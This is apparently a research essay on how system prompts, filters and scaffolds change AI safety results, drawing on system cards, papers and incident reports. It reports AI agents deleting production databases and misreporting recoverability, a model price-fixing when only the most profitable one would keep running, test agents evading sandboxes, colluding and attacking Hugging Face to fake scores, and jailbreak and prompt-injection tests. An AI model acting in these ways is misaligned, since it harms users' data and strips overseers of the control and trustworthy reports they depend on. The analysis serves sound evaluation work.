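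The improvements for Fable and Opus are well beyond chance, and so is Fable's lead over Sonnet on claude.ai. Sonnet's lead without a system prompt is slightly too small to rule out chance, so the data don't quite establish that the ranking reverses. They do support the claim that moving to claude.ai helps Fable more than it helps Sonnet, since the gains differ by 30 points, with a margin of error of about 19. The arithmetic is rough near the top of the scale, since a score of 96% can't be 6 points too low. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, but their scores without a system prompt still differ by 4 points, which gives a sense of the noise.

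Anthropic reports the claude.ai results for Fable with the filters and the switch to Opus active and a near-final version of the app's system prompt in place, so the 96% is a result for the whole configuration. The new filters target cyberattacks, biology and similar topics, so they probably weren't triggered in most conversations about self-harm, but the June figures alone can't show that the prompt caused the gain.

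Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for the next pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, settles most of this. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, yet appropriate responses still rose from 60% (±14) without a system prompt to 94% (±7) on claude.ai. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, also introduced since June, rose from 69% to 90% and from 63% to 90%, respectively. Because the filters were off, the system prompt is the obvious explanation. However, the reversal didn't recur, and the three newer models' scores on claude.ai are too close to rank.

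The 96% figure may also be optimistic. Before the June release, Anthropic's experts read transcripts, listed the faults and rewrote the system prompt to fix them. If they found those faults in the same scenarios later used for the final score, the prompt was fitted to the test, and Fable might do less well in new conversations with real people. The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 would also favour Fable, because the rewrite addressed faults that the reviewers had found in Fable's weights.

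A counselling service that rents the model through the API can't use either column directly, because it will write its own system prompt, which may be better or worse than none. If it writes nothing relevant, it risks results like the 58%, though the 96% shows that the same weights can behave much better when told what to avoid.

### What a prompt can repair

One sentence in a system prompt can correct for outdated knowledge in the weights, but only for users of the product that includes that prompt. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) in the United States has closed its helpline, and the system prompt on claude.ai directs people to a different organisation's helpline. Anthropic warns that the model may still recommend the closed one when used through the API, which doesn't include that prompt.

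Illegal drugs are a harder case. The model tended to give specific guidance, such as doses, when it seemed that the person would take the drug anyway and that the advice might make this safer. Anthropic changed Fable's system prompt to rule out advice on doses, timing and combinations even in those cases, while still allowing information that could save a life at that moment. Single-message results on claude.ai improved significantly. Anthropic said that building the same distinction into training was a priority for future models.

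In the self-harm conversations, the revised prompt made the model less likely to suggest substitutes such as drawing on the skin in red marker, or to give people diagnoses they had never mentioned. It had less effect on how often the model agreed with users that hurting themselves was an effective way to cope, and Anthropic said it would consider addressing this problem in training.

This points to the weights. The fault appeared in tests with no system prompt, so no prompt can have introduced it, and it partly persisted after an instruction was added specifically against it. A weak instruction could explain why the fault persisted, but not why it appeared without a prompt. The September results also make the weak-instruction explanation less likely. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is, and this only partially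 mitigated the problem. The newer model had evidently learned a similar habit, but its weights are different, so this wasn't a second attempt to fix the same model.

The faults that the prompt did remove were in the weights too, since nobody had written an instruction to suggest red marker. If a prompt suppresses a behaviour, the behaviour depends on what the model reads first, but the weights may still have the fault. The prompt may make it true that Fable 5 on claude.ai handles self-harm conversations appropriately, but the same claim about the weights is still false, because anyone can run them without the prompt.

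Nor does a system prompt always help. These are the corresponding results for long conversations about child safety:

| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% (±3) | 85% (±4) |

Sonnet's score fell by 7 points. The same calculation gives a margin of 5, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Anthropic doesn't explain it. The company notes that prompts vary between products, so the three models may have had different prompts, and the table can't show that the same prompt helped two models and harmed a third. The table does show that a model's surroundings can lower its score, a possibility that the small experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues had also raised. In September the prompt made no clear difference in long conversations about elections, where the 5.1 weights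 scored 90% without it and 88% with it.

Repairs can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Across all the single harmful requests in the June test, Fable's rate of unsafe answers fell from about 3.1% without a system prompt to 1.5% on claude.ai, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. Most people would accept that trade. But the lower refusal rate was measured without a system prompt and the lower rate of unsafe answers on claude.ai, so a company that quoted the two together would be describing a product that nobody can use.

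The system prompt can also hide a decline in the safety of the weights. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. On claude.ai, the rates were nearly identical, at 99.53% and 99.54%. A company that upgraded to the newer model on the bare API would therefore get more unsafe answers, even though users of the app would notice no change. The decline is visible only because Anthropic published both sets of results. Anthropic says that it grades this test strictly and that many of the failed answers discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

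Anthropic advises companies that build on the API to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. For child safety, it also recommends limiting who sees summaries of the model's reasoning, because these sometimes contained sensitive text that the model had correctly left out of its final answer. In giving this advice, Anthropic concedes that the better results depend on safeguards outside the weights. An operator who omits those safeguards gets results closer to those in the left-hand column.

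The claude.ai scores also apply only to a particular time. Anthropic calls the Fable results in the June card a "point-in-time snapshot" (of the whole configuration, not saved weights) because it updates prompts and filters on a different schedule from models. Between the June and September cards, Fable 5's score for self-harm conversations on claude.ai rose from 96% to 100%, which is within the margin of error. Its rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests rose from 98.51% to 99.54%, with margins of about a tenth of a point, so that rise is too large to be chance. The score without a system prompt is the same in both cards. A newer prompt could explain the rise, but so could changes to the test, which Anthropic says it updates routinely, or the filters, if they were on in one test and off in the other. Whatever the cause, anyone citing Fable 5's score on claude.ai needs to give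 the month.

### When the filters carry the claim

For self-harm, Anthropic would like the weights to respond well without help from the system prompt, and uses the prompt until they do. In cybersecurity, by contrast, it deliberately left the skills for finding and exploiting software flaws in the weights, where they are also useful to defenders. In the launch post, Anthropic writes that without safeguards Fable's abilities could be misused to cause serious damage, but also calls Fable a model it has "made safe for general use". Both statements can be true, because the first is about the weights alone and the second is about the weights behind filters.

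Evidence for the second statement therefore has to come from attempts to get past the filters. In one internal test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to make a model complete short hacking tasks, and it could rewind the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 behind their own default filters. Anthropic chose tasks that models of about that level could usually do, so that a failure would reflect a block or a refusal rather than a lack of skill.

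In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts to get past filters similar to Fable's on a different model, Opus 4.8. They had two successes on individual tasks and found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. Anthropic applied this result to Fable despite the different weights, whereas it had applied its alignment result to a product with the same weights and different filters. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters in the two systems don't match exactly, since they include a probe trained separately for each model. A private competition on Fable itself had no successes, but it received only 2,000 submissions.

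The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did better. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about attacking software. After about two more days they could sometimes get Fable through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a whole one. These results would refute an inability claim about the product. Anthropic had made a weaker claim, that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, and that it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous expert attack. It specified the conditions and period quite well but left the property, "hold up", vague. The classifiers lasted only hours if that means blocking every harmful answer, but they survived the first round of testing if it means preventing a complete attack.

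Tests of prompt injection give a clearer picture of one model behind different filters. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. In Anthropic's tests of models that operate a web browser, these attacks succeeded as follows:

| Model (with reasoning enabled) | No safeguards | Safeguards in use in June | Updated safeguards |
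|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 look about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but with the June safeguards, attacks succeeded thirteen times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 4.8. Those safeguards evidently worked better with Opus 4.8's weights, so a company can't measure a filter's effect on one model and assume it will be the same on every later model. The 0% figure did not yet apply to any product, because Anthropic was still planning to deploy the updated version.

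Fable launched with a filter that users could not notice, unlike those described so far. In the first version of its *System Card*, as quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against help with building frontier language models "will not be visible to the user". They limited the model's effectiveness on such requests. On 11 June, two days after the card's date, Anthropic changed the description to an ordinary filter that switches to Opus. Elsewhere in the card, it explains that the original safeguards modified Claude's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning, although Anthropic says the launched version did not increase signs of distress in the model.

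A hidden safeguard like this makes the evidence for other claims less reliable. Suppose a researcher asked Fable to help design a training system in those first days and got a poor answer. The weights might have been bad at the task, or the safeguard might have made the answer worse, and the researcher couldn't tell which from the answer. Nor could the researcher report accurately what had been tested. With the visible fallback, the researcher at least knows the name of the model that answered.

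### Blaming the prompt

Anthropic used prompts to compensate for faults in the weights. In 2025, by contrast, xAI twice blamed prompts for what Grok had written, using different terms each time.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and did not mention the underlying model. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

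In July, after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI said the cause was independent of the language model. It said it had found the responsible instructions through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system to see whether the fault goes away. The instructions told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

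The prompt accounts for more of Grok's behavior in the May explanation than in the July one. If xAI's account of May is right, someone put an instruction in the prompt asking for the political content, and Grok followed it too readily, even in absurd places. In July, none of the lines xAI named asked for antisemitism. They told Grok to be blunt and match tone. Given those instructions and some extremist posts, the weights produced more extremist posts. Removing the lines stopped this, so they were a cause, but not the only one.

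Whether the model itself failed depends on which prompts a claim about it covers. Both incidents are compatible with a claim that Grok's weights avoid hate speech under one approved prompt. The July incident contradicts the broader claim that they avoid it under any prompt an operator might plausibly write, since the developer's own product was running the prompt and there could hardly be better evidence that a prompt is plausible. The May incident is a weaker counterexample because an instruction to push a particular political message is closer to deliberate misuse by an insider.

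xAI could answer that following the system prompt is the model's job. There is something to this. Fable's 38-point gain in self-harm conversations was possible only because the weights respond strongly to instructions, and a model that ignored its operator would be hard to repair and nearly useless to build on. But obedience doesn't have to be uniform. Developers can train a model to follow a request for more care readily and to resist a push towards harm, and a good safety claim about weights would have to measure both.

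Anthropic's results suggest that a model that improves with a careful system prompt won't necessarily resist a bad one. The 5.1 weights gained 34 points from a careful prompt on self-harm. But they were less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and, when the harm seemed low, more often followed system prompts asking them to assert things they knew to be false. In the vending-machine simulation, the system prompt told the models to maximise their profits and warned that only the most profitable one would keep running. Fable fixed prices under that pressure but still refused to commit insurance fraud.

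In that simulation, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 competed under the same instructions as Fable, and neither initiated price-fixing. Fable sent many more emails than Opus, but even after adjusting for that, its rate of collusion was more than double. The instructions may well have encouraged the behaviour, but they can't explain why only one model started it. xAI's account lacks a comparison like this. The equivalent experiment for Grok would be to give several other models the July prompt and the same posts on X. If most of them also produced antisemitic replies, the prompt would be mostly to blame. If only Grok did, "independent of the underlying language model" would be hard to defend. The ablations xAI described varied the instructions but kept the weights fixed, so they could not distinguish between these cases.

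## Scaffolds: what changes when a model becomes an agent

A scaffold can change far more than a system prompt can. It controls how many times the model runs, what the model reads each time and what happens to the output, which may become an action such as a bank transfer. So when a model behaves badly as an agent, the weights may have a fault that didn't show up in ordinary chat, or the scaffold may have left out something the model needed.

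### One question in three scaffolds

Take an invented question in the style of a common test for social bias. "A 24-year-old and an 80-year-old both came late to the meeting. Who had forgotten the time? (A) The 24-year-old. (B) The 80-year-old. (C) The text does not say." The right answer is C. Without a scaffold, the model reads all of this at once and picks a letter. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared this direct use with three scaffolds, which would handle the question like this:

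- ReAct: the model writes down a thought, calls a tool if it wants one, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the question itself. The question and its options stay in view throughout.
- Multi-agent review: the model answers, and then the same model, under a different system prompt, acts as a critic and looks for anything unsafe, biased, sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) or false. The model may then revise its answer once. Nothing is lost, but the critic's instructions can push the answer in a particular direction.
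- Map-reduce: the model first splits the question into parts, perhaps "What do we know about the two people?" and "Which of them is more likely to forget the time?" Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one part without seeing the rest. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter.

Map-reduce can lose information. The worker that receives the second part doesn't get option C and may well name the 80-year-old. The final call receives option C, but it also receives a confident statement that the older person forgot.

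### The experiment and its main result

Gringras tested six models on 2,617 items, giving each model every item once directly and once through each scaffold. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards for its striking result. Some details changed later, including the main statistical model.

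The items came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that merely sound harmful. In the sycophancy test, users reveal their own views before asking for an opinion, and the model passes if it doesn't simply agree. Pooled over all four, the results were:

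| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct use, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent review | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Map-reduce therefore produced one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions (1 ÷ 0.073). The effects of the other two scaffolds are probably real but very small. Gringras had decided in advance to count a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if the 90% interval for its effect lay within 2 points of zero, and both of these met that standard.

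This result is less reassuring for ReAct than it looks, because the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. The rest amounted to a single model call with different instructions. None of the tools could reach the web or change anything.

In multi-agent review, opposite effects on different benchmarks cancel out in the average. The critic raised scores on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points, but on BBQ questions where the passage does contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the prompts inside the scaffold mattered more than the number of steps. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in how forcefully they told the model to check for bias. With minimal instructions, no model's accuracy on BBQ moved by more than 4 points. With the most forceful ones, accuracy fell in all six models, by between 2.3 points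 (Opus) and 22 points (Mistral), and models more often claimed that a passage didn't give the answer when it did.

### What map-reduce leaves out

To find out where the answer options went, Gringras recorded the text that reached each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Recognisable options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

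If the missing options cause the drop, putting them back should undo it. Gringras tried this on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five of the models, adding the options to every worker's prompt with a note to consider them. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
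| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered 29 of its 32 lost answers, so the scaffold explains nearly all of its losses. GPT-5.2 recovered 12 of 30 and Llama none of 15, so something else must explain most of theirs. The note to consider the options may also have helped, separately from the options themselves.

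Two scaffolds labeled "map-reduce" can also behave differently. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can run a map-reduce chain in which every worker sees the original question. On 50 BBQ items, that chain lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28.

Part of the drop may come from the measurement rather than the models' behaviour. In another experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, while correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by their letters and a language model judged the free answers, so these gaps include differences in scoring. Unreadable answers also counted as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces Opus's loss under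 map-reduce on the multiple-choice items from 14.7 points to 10.7.

### What the average conceals

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points. These are the shares of answers that resisted the user's view (Gemini has no valid results for this test):

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
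| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

In direct use, Opus leads Llama by 38 points. Under map-reduce the lead is 2.4 points, which could be chance with about 500 questions per model. A company that chose Opus because it was less sycophantic than Llama would lose nearly all of that advantage if it then built a map-reduce product.

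One possible explanation is how each model splits the question into sub-questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama did so for a quarter. When Opus repeated them, 18.7% of its final answers resisted the user's view, compared with 46.0% otherwise. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and it may not be causal, since the user's views may also have been harder to resist on the items where a model repeated them.

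Gringras also calculated that the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in scores and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Even a scaffold with a serious effect, such as making one more answer in fourteen unsafe, can explain this little, because most of the variation comes from differences between individual questions and answers. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and about 74% are safe, so the variance of a single answer is roughly 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The four averages in the first table have a variance of only about 0.0009, which is less than half a percent of 0.19. The benchmark figure is large partly because some tests are much harder than others. In direct use, models passed 90.8% of BBQ items but only 33.8% of the sycophancy items.

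Still, blaming the scaffold is a weak explanation unless the developer can name what it removed, added or changed. Two of these three scaffolds barely moved the average, and much of the harm done by the third came from a particular piece of missing text. Developers also can't assume that a good result without a scaffold will hold with one. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA rose by 9.7 points with a critic and fell by 37.8 under map-reduce.

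All four benchmarks are proxies, measuring bias, truthfulness, flattery and misplaced refusals. The study didn't test whether scaffolds affect deception or assistance with weapons. The scaffolds were simple versions written for the experiment. Gringras built the software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which could have favoured Opus in subtle ways. With Opus excluded from the analysis, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

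Scoring errors are another risk. In a side test of commercial agent toolkits, a program that looked for answer letters mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer, which produced a 48-point gap between two toolkits. The gap fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed the bug. The bug didn't affect the main experiment, but anyone who saw only the scores might have blamed the toolkit.

### The chat window, the API and web search

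Most people use a model through a company's app, while most researchers test it through the API. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, at the time the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. They put 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, to the website and to the API, with and without web search, three times each. These are the shares of correct answers:

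| | BBQ, website | BBQ, API | SafetyBench, website | SafetyBench, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 79.1% | 81.9% | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| Search | 75.9% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 80.6% |

Web search lowered accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench, it lowered the API's accuracy more than the website's, enough to reverse their ranking. The differences between the website and the API on BBQ could be due to chance.

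Some disagreement between the website and the API is expected, because repeating a question on either one can produce a different answer. On BBQ without search, two API runs disagreed 8.9% of the time, two website runs 10.0%, and a website run and an API run 13.0%. Comparing across the two added about 3 to 4 percentage points to the disagreement between repeated runs on the same one.

The sources differed far more. With search on, the website and the API shared only about 4% of their cited pages for a given question. A developer's API score would have predicted fairly well, within about 4 points, how often the website answered these tests correctly, but it would have been almost useless for predicting which web page about painkillers the website would show a parent. As outsiders, Encarnación and colleagues could not determine whether the system prompt, the filters, the search tool or something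 else caused the differences.

### Scaffolds that reveal a fault

In these tests the models only had to answer questions, but an agent can do harm directly. A model that has learned to refuse a harmful request in chat may not have learned to avoid taking the same action itself. Gringras cites MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who found that safety training did not prevent misaligned behaviour when models moved from chat to agentic tasks, and that safety tests with chat-like prompts failed to detect it. If so, the tendency was already in the weights rather than created by the agentic setting, and chat rarely revealed it.

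More recent experiments run the same weights in both settings. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each to five open-weight models as a plain chat message and again with tools available. The tools could, for example, transfer money, retrieve a patient's record or change a grade. A program then checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or filling in an approval field with "skip_approval". The main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

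share of refusals that fail to carry over = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) ÷ (refused in chat)

A model therefore can't get a worse result merely because it seldom refuses in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those with an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
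| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama look equally safe in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often once it had tools. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The models received the full harmful request here and could have refused it again. The tools are one cause of the unsafe calls, but the calls still contradict a developer's claim that these weights refuse harmful requests. A narrower claim about refusals in chat would still hold.

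One weakness is that the versions with tools also had different wording, since they named the tools to use. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) partly separates the two effects. When harmful requests were reworded in the language of agents but no tools were present, refusal rates stayed about the same, going from 97.1% to 99.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 94.1% to 96.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals became rarer once the models had tools, and rarer still when they had to act. So the wording alone is unlikely to explain what Gupta and colleagues found.

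These are fairly small or older models, but commercial ones have the problem too. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text and found that every model in its main comparison more often failed to refuse when it had tools. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, but its rate still rose from 13.6% to 18.1% with them.

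Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that tends to be stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This signal was weaker with tools present in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But the weaker signal explains only part of the unsafe behavior. When they restored it to its level in chat, only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls went away in four of the models, mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all. In Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with, 90% went away.

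An operator can reduce failed refusals without changing the model's weights. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with explicit safety reminders cut the share of failed refusals from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

### Scaffolds that create a fault

Agents on long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once. The scaffold then replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step known as compaction, and the model continues from that. If the summary omits a rule, the model no longer has that rule.

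Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens next. They put five models to work in simulated workplaces, each with a legitimate task and a limit on what the agent was authorised to do. An agent sorting a mailbox, for instance, was not allowed to delete messages. The forbidden action was technically possible, but there was always a permitted way to finish the job. In one comparison, the models worked with the full text, with a summary that kept the rules, or with a summary that left them out:

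| What the model could read | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0% |
| Summary with the rules | 0% |
| Summary without the rules | 87% |

Each row rests on 100 runs, so the zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In a separate test across ten other kinds of work, restoring the rules reduced violations from 62% to 0%, although the forbidden action was still available. The models followed the rules whenever they could see them, and the scaffold caused the failure by deleting the rules. By contrast, Qwen had everything it needed and still made the unsafe call.

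The violations don't refute a claim that the weights follow the rules an operator gives them, because the model no longer had the rules. They could still refute a broader claim that the model acts cautiously, since a cautious assistant would ask before deleting someone's mail even if nobody had forbidden it. A developer who made that broader claim could not blame the summary for the violations.

Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, so their experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in OpenCode, a popular open-source programming scaffold. One of their tasks was to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new program from the old one or wrapping it. On average, about one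 of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to change about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

A company that tracked only whether its agents finished their work might not notice if compaction removed their rules. When Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, task scores hardly changed for the two models that could read the most text at once. The summary usually kept the goal, and the agents could reread their own files to check their progress. But the rules were stored only in the summary, so any that it left out were lost.

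In OpenCode's default set-up, the model that does the task also writes the summary, and some models dropped many more rules than others. The scaffold deletes the original text, but the weights determine what the summary keeps, so changing either could fix the fault. A developer could train the model to write better summaries, or the scaffold could keep the original task prompt in place, as some scaffolds already do.

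A change to the scaffold may help one model and do little for another, though. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave search agents questions that the available material could not answer. When Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 used an ordinary search tool, their answers acknowledged this only 24.4% of the time on average. An instruction in the prompt raised the figure to 32.3%, and a search tool that returned an explicit refusal instead of results raised it to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the prompt instruction raised the average from 1.4% to 17.3%, while the refusing tool raised it only to 3.2%.

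## Failures in other companies' setups and in test environments

The researchers who studied scaffolds controlled the weights, the tools and the instructions, and could change one at a time. Commercial agents usually come from more than one company, and the data they work on may be stored on another firm's servers. When an agent does damage, each company can blame another company's component.

### A deleted database

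In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that a single request to Railway, the company hosting the data, wiped the database and its backups.

Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that, in his view, markets safety faster than it delivers it. Press coverage gave more prominence to the model, which Tom's Hardware named in its headline, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* pointed to PocketOS's own setup, in which the agent had production-level access when it could have worked in a test environment. The OECD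 incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributed the harm to the agent's autonomous decision.

All these explanations can be true at once. If the agent had had access only to a test copy, it could not have touched live data. If the request that deleted the database could not also have deleted the backups, Crane could have restored the data. If the model had asked before deleting anything, neither the agent's access nor the backup setup would have mattered that day.

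In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, another programming service, deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin complained on X that Replit "goes rogue", SFist (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring old versions and a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and a postmortem.

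In these statements Masad treated the failure as Replit's own. Every fix he listed lies outside the weights, but that is weak evidence about where the fault lay, because separate databases protect live data equally well whether the problem was in the model or its instructions.

Both agents also wrote confessions. Replit's agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had panicked. Cursor's agent listed the safety rules it had broken, according to the post Crane published on X as lifeof_jer. If those rules were in the model's context when it sent the request, the case resembles Qwen's unsafe tool calls more than the violations that followed when a summary left out the rules. But a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion,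 and he then recovered the data himself. A log of the exact text the model received just before the deletion would be much better evidence than a confession, and the company that makes the scaffold is most likely to have one.

Even if the log showed that the rules were in place, Anthropic could reply that its published tests did not involve Cursor or PocketOS's permissions, and that operators have to add their own safeguards, as its Fable 5 card advises for users in distress. The deletion would not disprove a claim about Anthropic's own tests, but it would disprove a claim that these weights never delete live data without asking, whatever ordinary coding tool they run in. PocketOS most needed a different claim, about how Cursor behaves with this model inside it and access to a live system.

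Agent makers seldom publish evidence for their safety claims. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by academic researchers, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. A customer may therefore have no test results for the product, even when detailed results exist for the model it uses.

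### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models also did damage from inside their developers' own tests. To find out how well a model can hack, a company has it attack practice targets with the cyber filters off. The remaining protections are whatever the model learned in training and the walls of the test environment, known as a sandbox. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had entered other companies' systems:

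| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Systems entered | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and some accounts elsewhere | Three organisations |
| Models | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents involved) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Open by mistake, although the prompt said there was none |
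| Cyber filters | Off | Off |
| Causes named outside the weights | Missing production safeguards, impossible tasks, messages between agents | A misconfigured test environment |
| Fault conceded in the model | Misaligned behaviour, partly reinforced in training | At first, that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour; later, severe misalignment |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident that occurred while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a program through one specified flaw. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had discovered a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.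 METR interprets the attack as mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fake success on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were searching for the answers.

OpenAI stresses in its technical report that these conditions do not reflect its products. The models ran without the filters and system prompts that customers get, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The model behind most of the activity was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

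The test itself also encouraged cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93 ÷ 198 compared with 0.07 ÷ 700).

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT scaffold and system prompt. It also describes a similar drop with the scaffold and prompt of Codex, its coding agent, but calls those experiments preliminary.

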